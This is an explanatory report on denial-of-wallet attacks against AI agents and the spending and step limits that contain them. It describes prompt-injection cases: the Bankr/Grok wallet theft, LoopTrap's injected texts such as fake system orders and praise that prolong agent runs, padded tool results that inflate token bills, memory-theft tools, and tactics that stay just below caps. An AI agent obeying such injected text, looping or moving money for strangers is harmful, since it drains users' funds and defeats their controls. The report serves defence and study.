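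Here the attacker took 174,000 dollars in one transfer, which a per-transaction cap of 500 dollars would have stopped. The attacker could have switched to smaller transfers, but with a daily cap of 500 dollars, stealing the same amount would have taken 348 days. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists both caps as default settings. When the two caps are equal, the per-transaction cap is redundant, because any payment above 500 dollars would also exceed the daily cap.

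Limits might not have protected Grok's wallet, however. Before posting the Morse code, the attacker sent the wallet a digital membership token for Bankr's club. BeInCrypto reports that the token activated the wallet's full transfer capabilities. According to the security company Giskard (2026), it let Grok bypass Bankr's standard transfer limits. In both accounts, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions without anyone's approval.

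Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, that a cap protects the user only if the agent cannot authorise raising it. The wallet company Cobo says in *spend limits* that it fixes an agent's limits once its agreement with the user takes effect.

A dollar cap also depends on the price used for whatever the wallet holds. The stolen tokens were worth about 0.006 cents each. If a monitor used a tenth of that price, a $500 cap would let $5,000 worth of tokens leave the wallet.

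Bankr said that 80% of the money came back. The group representing DRB's holders says the attacker offered to return it only after they had found out who he was, so technical safeguards contributed little to the recovery. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers lost that rule when they rewrote the agent. They have since restored it.

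Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed manipulation of the agent, while one victim suspected the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. If the victim was right, no cap on Bankr's servers would have helped, because a thief with the keys can send money without going through Bankr. A cap written into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, could still apply. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that such caps are hard to tamper with, but changing them is slow and costs a fee.

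### Caps over a day, a week and a month

Wallet providers now offer several caps at once. Circle's *custom policies* describes separate caps per transaction, day, week and month on transfers of USDC, Circle's digital dollar. Its sample policy sets these at 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC.

Each longer cap lowers the total that the shorter ones would allow. Spending 500 a day would come to 3,500 a week, but the weekly cap limits it to 2,000. Four such weeks would come to 8,000, but the monthly cap limits that to 5,000. An attacker who took as much as possible in payments of 100 would have taken 500 by the end of the first day, 2,000 by the fourth and 5,000 by the sixteenth. The longer caps therefore let the user set a daily cap high enough for a busy day without risking the same amount every day of the month.

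A daily cap of 500 that resets at midnight lets an agent spend 500 at 11:59 p.m. and another 500 two minutes later. A rolling cap prevents this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours at each payment. Bankr and Circle use rolling caps.

On a blockchain, an agent can also give another program permission to withdraw tokens from a wallet later, after the agent has finished. Circle counts the full amount of the permission against the caps when the agent submits the permission. If Circle counted only withdrawals, an agent could grant ten permissions in a day to withdraw 500 tokens each before any of them counted toward the caps.

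According to Circle's *command reference*, users who set no limits get a default limit of 100 USDC a month, which is still enough to buy 33 of the fake 3-dollar licences.

Cumulative caps are especially useful for agents that pay for each web request. Under the x402 protocol, a server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Each payment may be tiny, but an agent can make thousands. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends a per-transaction cap of around 1 USDC and an hourly or daily cap, which limits total spending however many calls the agent makes. Fireblocks enforces both caps on its own systems, outside the agent's code. It also warns that checking the wallet's balance is no substitute, because the check doesn't stop an agent with a well-funded wallet from paying whatever the seller charges.

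European payment law combines a per-payment limit with a cumulative one. Articles 11 and 16 of EU Regulation 2018/389 let customers make contactless and small online payments without a PIN or similar proof of identity, as long as each payment is within one limit and the total or number of payments since they last gave proof is within another. A thief with a stolen card can therefore tap it a few times before the terminal requires the PIN. Reaching the cumulative limit triggers a request for approval instead of blocking all further spending, and each approval resets the count. An agent's wallet could work the same way, provided the agent can't supply the proof itself.

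Mao and colleagues note that American law requires money services businesses to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars and also prohibits structuring, which means breaking up a sum to stay below a threshold. Investigators can look into a customer's intentions afterwards, but a monitor has to decide before the next payment goes through, so a plain total of the payments suits it better.

### Permitted payees and signed mandates

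A list of permitted payees restricts where the money can go. It would have stopped both the payment for the fake licence and the transfer from Grok's wallet, unless the user had put the attacker on the list. It also reduces what an attacker can collect from many users, because the attacker would have to get onto each user's list. Bankr offers such a list but leaves it off by default.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates that state what the user has authorised the agent to buy. Mao and colleagues explain that AP2 separates the declared intent from the payment, so a verifier can compare the two before any money moves.

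How much a mandate helps depends on its wording. A mandate to buy one train ticket for at most 80 dollars would rule out a software licence, but a mandate to buy whatever a coding project needs, at up to 5 dollars an item, would allow the fake licence. Unless the verifier kept a total or accepted each mandate only once, one confirmation could cover several payments, and the agent could make the same purchase again the next day. Mao and colleagues recommend tying an agent's permissions to a narrow task instead of giving it standing authority over a wallet.

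### A worked example

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent spend up to 20 dollars per payment and 50 dollars in any 24 hours. The agent may pay only a hosting company, a domain registrar and a data provider. On Monday morning, the agent comes across the fake licence.

| Time | Requested payment | Spent in past 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 18 dollars, hosting company | 0 | Paid |
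| Monday 09:40 | 3 dollars, fake licence | 18 | Refused: payee not on the list |
| Monday 10:15 | 20 dollars, data provider | 18 | Paid |
| Monday 11:00 | 20 dollars, data provider | 38 | Refused: total would be 58 |
| Monday 11:05 | 12 dollars, data provider | 38 | Paid |
| Tuesday 08:30 | 5 dollars, domain registrar | 50 | Refused: total would be 55 |
| Tuesday 09:05 | 5 dollars, domain registrar | 32 | Paid |

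Without the payee list, the fake site could take 16 payments of 3 dollars on a day when the agent bought nothing else. The monitor would refuse a seventeenth, which would bring the total to 51 dollars. The 16 payments would leave only 2 dollars that day for genuine purchases, so the hosting bill would go unpaid. If this happened every day for 30 days, the site would collect 1,440 dollars. A monthly cap of 200 dollars would reduce that to 198.

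With the list but no daily cap, the agent could still pay a permitted company over and over. If the data provider let outsiders sell through its site, for example, an attacker could offer a worthless data set there and get the agent to buy it repeatedly. The daily cap would limit that loss to 50 dollars a day.

The list has to identify the final recipient. The fake licence site took card payments through Stripe, which handles payments for many businesses. If the developer had listed Stripe, the monitor would have let the $3 payment through.

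The other difficulty is that the developer has to add a new payee to the list whenever the agent needs a genuine licence from a company it has never paid. The developer might also add the fake site, after visiting it and finding what looks like ordinary documentation with a modest price. Bankr's list has a waiting period, which gives the user time to reconsider but also delays genuine purchases.

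## Injected text that keeps an agent running

An attacker can carry out a denial-of-wallet attack just by putting text on a web page that gets an agent to keep working. If the agent still finishes the task, the user may not notice until the bill arrives.

### How an agent decides that it has finished

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for an agent to stop. Some programs stop when the model writes a reply with no tool call, as the email assistant does. Others ask the model after each step whether the task is complete. A third group uses a check outside the model, such as a test that new code must pass or a person who approves the work. Most production systems use one of the first two, because many tasks have no result that a test can check.

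Without an outside check, the model judges its own progress from a long context that includes text written by strangers. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find out whether a supplier is reliable, and the supplier's page recommends confirming every claim with several independent sources. The model may decide that it has more to do. Unlike the forged invoice, this recommendation involves nothing outside the job. It only makes more of the job seem to remain, and a careful assistant might have checked more sources anyway.

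Agents also misjudge their progress when nobody is attacking them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes agents that count their own analyses and self-checks as progress, even when this work brings them no nearer the goal. A second model that reads only the conversation may make the same mistake, because the evidence that a task is finished may be outside the conversation, such as in another system's delivery record.

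### Breaking Agents

Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Breaking Agents* (July 2024). They tried to make an agent either repeat an action until it reached its program's step limit or carry out a harmless but irrelevant action, such as sending an email to a particular address. One such email does little damage, but an agent that sends one after every message it reads is sending spam.

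Zhang and colleagues ran 144 test cases in which a language model played the part of more than 300 tools. They counted how many tasks the agent failed:

| Model | No attack | Loop attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

The irrelevant-action attack was weaker, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate to 26.4%. The failure rates are based on the agents' self-reports. In a version published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found false-positive rates of only 1% to 2%.

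All these figures come from attacks placed in the user's own instruction, which a stranger normally can't edit. To test text from strangers, the team built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for CSV data files. The loop attack succeeded against the Gmail agent 90% of the time through the user's instruction, but only 20% of the time through a received email. The irrelevant-action attack succeeded 60% of the time by email. Both attacks failed against the CSV agent when placed in its files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email and the chat service Discord, cites this work as showing endless loops "with over 80% success", which is true only if the attacker controls the user's instruction.

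The attacks also spread between agents. When the attacker controlled one Gmail agent, its messages caused loops in other Gmail agents 30% of the time and irrelevant actions 50% of the time. When a CSV agent passed its results to a Gmail agent, the rates were 80% for loops and 75% for irrelevant actions. The CSV agent had resisted the attacks itself, but an attacker with direct access to it could still use it to reach the next agent.

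Asking the model to screen its instructions caught few of the loops. When asked whether an instruction was harmful or broke the rules, the model flagged every attempt at data theft but none of the loops. When asked whether the instruction would deliberately cause a malfunction, it flagged 20% of the loops if it saw the whole prompt and none if it saw only the injected part.

### Longer runs that still finish the task

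Users will soon investigate an agent that fails most of its tasks. Later attacks give them less reason to do so by letting the agent succeed. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built malicious tool servers that requested further steps from the agent before returning the real result. The output of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 260 tokens per request to 81,830 on one benchmark, and the attack both prolonged the task and left a correct answer 96.2% of the time. In the worst case, Mistral Large wrote 658 times as many tokens as usual.

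The experiment capped each model reply at 16,384 tokens, but the average Llama run produced almost five times that many. A cap of *M* tokens per reply still allows *nM* tokens over *n* replies, just as a cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending.

An attacker can keep an agent running with a tool that gives only true information. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, gave agents a tool that accurately reported whether background work had finished, along with a request to confirm that it had before stopping. New updates kept arriving, so the work stayed unfinished and the agents kept checking. On one office task, Qwen3.8-27B went from 5 tool calls to 200, the most the test allowed, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 5 to 26. In a shorter test where the updates stopped after ten, Qwen finished normally after 37 calls. The attacker in this study is a customer who supplies both the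 request and the tool, and the company running the agent pays the bill.

### LoopTrap

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether text injected by an attacker could prolong an agent's work, an attack they call termination poisoning. The attacker knows what type of task the agent is doing and can edit a page, document or tool result that the agent will read, but can't see the agent's instructions or change the injected text during the run.

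The experiments tested agents built on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require skills such as web browsing and handling files. The tools were simulated to keep broken links and other accidents from affecting the results. The main measure was the number of steps an agent took with the injected text divided by the number without it.

The team designed ten attack strategies. Three misrepresent progress, for example by setting a coverage target that the agent never reaches. Three apply pressure, such as a fake order from the system or a warning that stopping would waste the work done so far. Two make the task endless, either by requiring checks of earlier checks or by making steps depend on one another in a circle. The remaining two encourage the agent to continue, one with praise and the other with a made-up score. Across all agents and tasks, these fixed strategies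 produced 2.33 times as many steps.

The team then built LoopTrap, a program that tailors the injected text to its target. It first asks the agent four trivial questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without injected text, to learn which kinds of pressure prolong the agent's work. It then chooses a strategy, writes three versions that fit the task and plants the one it rates highest. If that fails, it analyses the agent's behaviour and tries again, up to three times a round for 20 rounds. It also saves successful approaches for later tasks.

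With LoopTrap, agents took an average of 3.57 times as many steps and used 3.93 times as many tokens. For 86.3% of agent-task combinations, LoopTrap found a text that more than doubled the number of steps. The maximum was 25 times as many steps, but the paper doesn't identify the agent or task.

| Model | Average of ten fixed strategies | Best fixed strategy | LoopTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 2.34 | 4.31 |
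| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 4.22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 2.80 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.61 |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 4.37 | 4.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 2.49 |

It is hard to tell how much the tailoring helped. For four of the eight models, the best fixed strategy from the first experiment beat LoopTrap's average. But when Xu and colleagues reran the best fixed strategies for comparison, the strategies' average fell from 3.14 to 2.61, and LoopTrap beat them on every model. The paper doesn't explain the drop. LoopTrap's gain on Gemini 3 Pro is large against either set of results, so a model that resists standard texts may still be vulnerable to tailored ones.

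LoopTrap also has the advantage of reading a record of the agent's reasoning and actions between attempts. The attacker in the paper's scenario, who plants text on a web page, can't see that record but could practise first on their own copy of a similar agent.

These models are now old. In *OverServe*, Yu and colleagues tried an adapted version of LoopTrap on two newer models, with a limit of 40 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.5 to 4 times as many tool calls as usual, and Qwen3.8-27B made 2 to 10 times as many. At ten times its usual number, Qwen had made 40 calls, so it might have continued without the limit.

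### Why success depended on the agent and the task

Models differ in which injected text keeps them running. The fake system order made Kimi K2 Thinking take 2.80 times as many steps, but telling it to check its own checks had almost no effect (0.94 times). Grok 4 was vulnerable to both, taking 3.80 and 3.86 times as many steps. On one task, Kimi abandoned a nearly correct line of reasoning to follow the fake order, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the same text. Removing LoopTrap's initial questions lowered its average from 3.57 to 2.95, which suggests that knowing a model's weaknesses helps the attacker.

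How much injected text prolongs a run depends on the task, because some answers are easier to check than others. An agent can confirm the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but on a history question there is always another source to consult. The fake order produced 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics. Praise produced 3.71 times as many on history.

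One task was to find which two members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, have capitals furthest apart. GPT-4o normally took six steps. A fixed text urging it to cover the topic thoroughly added only one step. LoopTrap's text divided the task into phases and called for the distance between every pair of capitals, with several sources for each. GPT-4o searched site after site for a table of distances, then stopped looking and calculated them from coordinates. It took 24 steps to reach the same answer as before.

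An operator can therefore make it harder for injected text to keep an agent running by giving the agent a task whose completion ordinary code can check. Code can check "reply to every unread email" by counting the unread emails, but it can't tell when "research this supplier" is finished. Xu and colleagues suggest having a separate module check the agent's progress, but haven't tested this against attackers who know about the module. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which trusted code uses business records to confirm that each subtask is done before the agent can start the next.

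### Endless loops in the agent's own code

An agent can also run on because of a programming mistake. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July, looked for such mistakes with IAL-Scan, a tool that examines an agent's code without running it. "IAL" stands for infinite agentic loop, in which a program can keep calling models, tools or other agents with no effective limit. IAL-Scan works as follows:

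1. It translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits.
2. It draws a graph of how these lead to one another, including links that the framework creates behind the scenes, such as the return from a tool to the model.
3. It finds every cycle in the graph, meaning a path that can lead back to its own start.
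4. It keeps the cycles that can repeat costly calls or make the stored text grow, and discards those with a firm limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, removes likely false alarms from what is left.

A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools has no firm limit, because the model might never stop. Limiting an inner agent to ten turns also doesn't limit the total number of turns if an outer loop can restart the agent any number of times.

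Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. It found 340 suspicious loops and reported 74 after filtering. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six had limits that the tool missed.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is higher. The team found seven more faults by reviewing alerts from two other AI-based methods, and all three methods may have missed others.

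Retries without a cap accounted for 17 of the 68 faults, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14. One of the faults was in a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as an example for developers. If the language model returned an empty reply, the program added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. In another project, LiteRAG, the program kept asking the model for a plan until it got one in the right format.

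### Attacks, retry faults and per-action checks

In a retry fault, the code repeats a step whether or not the model treats the job as finished, and a few badly formatted replies can start the loop without an attack. In termination poisoning, the code may be correct, and the model chooses each extra step because it treats the job as unfinished. IAL-Scan can't detect termination poisoning because nothing in the code reveals it. Agents can also turn a harmless request into endless work. Those in *Agents of Chaos* readily started background processes with no stopping condition.

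An attacker can also exploit a retry fault. Hou and colleagues consider an outsider who sends the agent a document, link or support ticket that triggers repeated errors. This attack doesn't depend on the model following injected instructions, so training it to resist them may not help.

A per-action control would allow both kinds of loop. In the ASEAN example, every step was an ordinary search, page fetch or calculation related to the user's question. The searches also varied, so even a filter that blocked exact repeats of earlier calls would have missed many of them. In a retry fault, the calls may be identical, so a per-action control that allows the first call will also allow the rest.

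A runtime monitor that checks tool calls misses some loops, such as the one in LiteRAG, where the planner repeats calls to the model. A limit that stops this loop must count model calls as well, and must cover the whole run so that restarting an inner agent doesn't reset it. Cost caps and circuit breakers, which halt an agent after too much spending or too many failures, can do this if the developer puts them outside the loop. They may still act too late when the repeated step is a payment, because a single retry can pay a bill twice if the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost.

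## Budgets on tokens, calls and cost

Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so a long run costs money even if every tool is free. Denial-of-wallet attacks exploit this by running up the victim's bill. *Persistent Billable State* by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) traces the term to serverless computing, where customers pay each time their code runs and an attacker can trigger runs cheaply.

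OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, counts denial of wallet as a form of "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to applications that let people run a model excessively and without control. The result can be a huge bill, a service too slow for anyone else to use, or a copy of the model that a competitor trains on its answers. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source may make in a given period, and capping queued and total actions. A limit per source works against an outsider who floods a service with requests, but less well against injected text, because those requests come from the victim's own agent. SC Media reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the new ranking that OWASP (2026) published in August.

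### Why each step costs more than the last

The model rereads the whole text at every step, so the provider charges for an email again at every step after the agent fetches it. Suppose the email assistant starts with 2,000 input tokens and each tool result adds 1,000.

| Model call | Input tokens for this call | Total input tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
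| 3 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 |
| 40 | 41,000 | 860,000 |

Going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the total input tokens by 3.7. In general, if the first input has *P* tokens and each tool result has *T*, then *N* calls process *NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2 input tokens, not counting the model's own replies. The second term grows with the square of *N*, so it makes up most of the total in long runs.

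An attacker can raise the bill by making results longer or by adding steps. If the assistant fetches a page of 10,000 tokens after the first of 40 calls, the provider charges for that page in each of the 39 later calls, for a total of 390,000 tokens.

OWASP's 2026 guide, which SC Media quotes, describes a session in which the cost per turn rises from about 0.1 cents at the start to about 50 cents by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the session costs about 25 dollars and a dozen such sessions cost about 300 dollars, yet no single request is large enough to trigger a limit.

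Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this discount halved costs on Mistral's service but saved only 0.9% on Groq's, where 2% of the input qualified.

### An attack through a tool's results

In a September 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues built a malicious tool that returned plausible but padded results and suggested a next step, such as looking at page 2. The tool was already connected to the agent, so the attacker needed no password or access to the victim's computer.

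The tests covered 243 sessions on models from six families, all now old. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call, partly because each attack opened with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens. At list prices, attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents. An attacker would need many such sessions to cause serious damage rather than a nuisance.

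The program could keep costs down by deleting old tool results, but the agent may still need them. On tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion. When ordinary code replaced each old result with a short summary of its facts, they succeeded in 10 of 12 cases on one provider and 11 of 12 on the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. Summarising lowers the cost of each step but doesn't limit how many steps the agent takes.

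### Four limits on a session

Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits, which the program checks before it sends the accumulated text back to the model:

1. A token cap limits the input for one turn and for the whole session.
2. Growth detection stops a session whose input suddenly gets much longer.
3. Call caps limit how many turns in a row may use tools, how many calls one turn may make and how many the session may make.
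4. A cost cut-off stops the session once its model bill passes a set sum.

For growth detection, let *p*ₜ be the number of input tokens at turn *t*, and let *g* = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ be the increase since the previous turn. The session stops if

*g* > *A*, or if both *g* > *R* × *p*₁ and *g* > 2,000.

The first test catches any very large increase. The second catches an increase that is large compared with the first input, and the floor of 2,000 tokens prevents false alarms when that input was tiny. The team tried three sets of thresholds:

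| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| *A*, largest increase in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| *R*, largest increase relative to first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

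With the moderate settings, a session that starts at 1,000 tokens stops if one turn adds more than 3,000. A session that starts at 5,000 stops only if a turn adds more than 10,000.

A cost cut-off also covers the model's replies, which the token cap and growth detection mostly miss. An attacker can exploit that gap by asking for long answers, since output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and cost four times as much on the Mistral model in these tests. But the cut-off counts only the model's tokens, so if a tool charges for each call, the operator has to add those charges to the total.

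### How much each limit saved

The team replayed 41 recorded attacks against the limits, and all three settings stopped every one. In a replay the attacker can't react, so this is an easier test than a live attack. To see which limits mattered, the team then took six attacks and removed one limit at a time from the moderate setting:

| Attack | Cost with all four limits | Cost without growth detection |
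|---|---|---|
| The same padded result each time | $0.022 | $0.151 |
| Padding that changes its form | $0.024 | $0.100 |
| Work spread over several tools | $0.128 | $0.128 |
| Small results first, large ones later | $0.020 | $0.128 |
| Requests for long answers | $0.010 | $0.114 |
| Results sized to stay below the suspected limits | $0.008 | $0.117 |

Removing any of the other three limits left all these costs unchanged. Growth detection usually acted first, at the second or third turn, and the other limits served as a backstop that kept the cost between 10 and 15 cents. In another comparison, a slightly adjusted growth detector held attacks to 5.1% of their full cost, while a plain ceiling of 20,000 input tokens held them to 26.1%.

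### What the limits did to ordinary tasks

At the moderate setting, growth detection stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions, both of which had opened with a very short input. The 20,000-token ceiling stopped none.

The cap on consecutive tool turns did far more harm, interrupting all 60 of the longer tasks at the sixth turn when they needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to account for the growth of the retained text. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the cost cut-off stopped 7 of the 60 tasks before they finished.

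To reduce that harm, the team tried a budget that grows with progress. It starts at 10 cents and rises to 13 and then 16 as ordinary code confirms that the agent has reached certain milestones, so the agent can't raise it just by claiming progress. On 24 new tasks with the model Mistral Small 4, agents completed 22 with the growing budget and 13 with a fixed cap of 10 cents. The fixed cap cut off nine tasks, while the growing budget cut off none. The average cost rose from 9.9 cents with the fixed cap to 11.3 with the growing budget.

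The team didn't test a plain 16-cent cap, which might have let just as many tasks finish. The milestones should still help against an attack that keeps the agent from making progress, because the agent would stop at 10 cents instead of 16. They would help less against text that sends the agent on a long detour to the right answer, as LoopTrap did, because the agent would still reach each milestone.

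How much work an agent can do under a dollar cap also depends on the provider's discounts. Agents with the fixed cap completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first and 9 of 12 when it came second, possibly because the provider was by then charging less for text it had already processed.

### Forcepoint's simulation

The security company Forcepoint gave a simpler demonstration in September 2026. Its research agent looked up a subject in a source that an attacker had filled with "related topics". Each lookup returned more topics, and the agent followed them as its instructions required. SC Media reports that it made 500 tool calls, which cost 10 dollars. The agent made one call and spent 2 cents when it had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and a circuit breaker that detected the sudden spread of tasks.

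Forcepoint simulated the lookup tool and chose both the price of 2 cents per call and the maximum of 500 calls. The 10 dollar total is the product of those two numbers, and the fixed price leaves out the rising cost of processing the accumulated text. Because all three controls were on together, the comparison can't show which one was needed. An agent that stops after one lookup has probably not done much research. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world.

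### Sixty-three overruns without an attacker

Most known overruns were reported in users' complaints. In *Token Budgets* (June 2026), Khan searched the GitHub issue pages of 21 agent projects for words such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget", and kept 110 entries, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. The others were mainly requests for budget features and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost $235 in four days to a loop in the step that shortens long conversations.

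| Main cause | Entries out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the operator couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 |
| Work passed to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings lost on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The counts by cause are rough, because a second person who sorted the same entries agreed with Khan only moderately. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, since Khan chose projects partly because people had complained about their costs, and left out closed products. Khan found no case in which a project fixed the problem before a user had paid for it, which is unsurprising because people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

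The catalogue covers accidents, though an attacker can also trigger a retry loop on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of tool servers and connecting code for any of their four kinds of limit, and found one in only 71. This is weak evidence of how many agents run without limits, because the search covered the tools' side and the team argues that the limits belong in the program that runs the agent.

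### Reserving the cost before the call

A monitor can check the price of a payment before approving it, but it can't calculate the cost of a model call until the model finishes its reply. Many budget tools therefore allow a call whenever the total is below the cap, and add the cost afterwards. With a cap of 10 cents and 9.9 cents already spent, a call that costs 5 cents brings the total to 14.9 cents. If ten agents make such a call at the same moment, the total reaches 59.9 cents, because the tool checks each call against a total of 9.9 cents.

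To prevent this, the monitor can calculate an upper bound *r* on the cost of the call from the length of the input and the maximum length of the reply. As with a payment, it allows the call only if the new total would not exceed the budget *B*, but it counts sums reserved for unfinished calls as already spent. After the call, it replaces *r* with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget. The total can't exceed *B* as long as *r* is never lower than the actual cost.

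Khan compared this method with five existing setups under a 2-cent cap. Three of the five limited the number of steps, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in each of 30 runs, while the reservation method never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had switched off the model's randomness, but the method also stayed within the cap in another 160 runs, most of them with randomness on.

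Reservation leaves part of the budget unused. Khan's default estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so the monitor blocks some calls that would have fit within the budget. In a test with a 5-cent cap, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks and blocked the other 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents. Asking the provider to count the tokens first gives a much closer estimate but adds one to two seconds to each call.

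The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. Khan warns that some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on reply length doesn't cover, and that an attacker may be able to craft text that the estimator undercounts.

### A budget that a program cannot copy

Reservation also needs care when several sub-agents share a budget. In another of Khan's experiments, three sub-agents had 60 units to spend between them, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each checked the shared total, made a call for 23 units and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so they spent 69 units, and this happened in all 30 runs. A lock fixes the problem by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the total and reserve its share, but the programmer has to remember to use it.

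With Khan's library for the programming language Rust, a program doesn't compile if it spends the same budget twice or uses a budget after splitting it. The library defines a type called Budget whose values a program can't copy and can use only once. Spending takes in the old budget and returns a smaller one. Splitting takes in a budget and returns two whose amounts add up to the original.

With 100 units, each of the three sub-agents received 33, enough to cover its estimate of 31, and together they spent 69. With 60 units, each received 20 and the monitor refused all three calls, although the budget could cover two. The lock allowed one call with the same 60 units, so splitting a budget can leave more of it unspent than sharing it.

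The Rust type keeps the accounting correct, but the program still enforces the cap by subtraction at run time. In Khan's tests, a correctly locked counter in Python also stayed within the cap. Khan says the library is not a defence against adversaries, because anyone whose code can create a new budget can get round it. Text injected into an agent can't create a new budget unless one of the agent's tools can.

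### Sub-agents with their own allowances

If every sub-agent gets a fresh budget, total spending is no longer limited to the first agent's budget. Suppose each agent may spend 10 cents and start five sub-agents, and sub-agents may be nested three levels deep. There can then be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, which may spend $15.60 in total. If each agent must instead fund its sub-agents from its own budget, the total limit stays at 10 cents however many agents there are.

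The alternative is a single pool that all the agents draw from. When Khan ran four sub-agents on one pool of 5 cents, they stayed within it, but one made 11 calls and another only 2. If a poisoned page got one sub-agent to keep working, that sub-agent could empty the pool before the others had finished. Splitting the budget limits the loss to one agent's share, so it suits sub-agents that read untrusted text. A pool wastes less money when the sub-agents don't read untrusted text.

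Copies of a program on different servers raise the same problem, because Khan's Budget exists only within one running program. If a company runs ten copies and gives each a daily budget of 100 dollars, together they can spend 1,000 dollars a day. The company needs a counter that all ten share, or has to give each copy a tenth of the total budget.

### Counters that start again

A session budget limits an attacker only if the attacker can't start new sessions. If a company's agent opens a session for every support ticket and may spend 10 cents on each, an attacker who sends 5,000 tickets overnight can cost the company 500 dollars without exceeding any session's budget. A daily spending cap of 50 dollars on tickets from new customers would stop the loss after 500 tickets, but genuine new customers would then get no answer until the next day.

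Zhang and colleagues recommend caps at several levels, set by the provider, the company, the developer and the user. A lower level can tighten the limits it inherits but not loosen them, so the tightest cap applies. An account limit at the provider is a useful outermost cap because a fault in the company's code can't switch it off, though it doesn't separate one agent's spending from another's.

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) found that agent frameworks typically allow only 5 to 20 tool calls for each user request. The study tested an attack that used a malicious tool to extract what an agent remembered about its user. The attack obtained 80.0% of the stored records when there was no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% when they triggered it only 20 times. This comparison did not vary the cap on calls, but it shows that an attacker with fewer chances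 gets less. The cap slowed the theft by ending each round of the attack, but the attack resumed by itself during the user's later requests, even in new sessions, because the text it had left in the agent's memory was still there. An operator who wants a firm limit has to keep the count across sessions or remove the attacker's text from memory.

### Spending exactly up to the cap

An attacker who knows the limits can stay just below them. Zhang and colleagues constructed seven such sessions. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, one fewer than growth detection would allow, until the token cap stopped the session at the third turn. The most expensive session cost 10.5 cents, exceeding the 10-cent cut-off because the cut-off counts each reply only after the model has written it.

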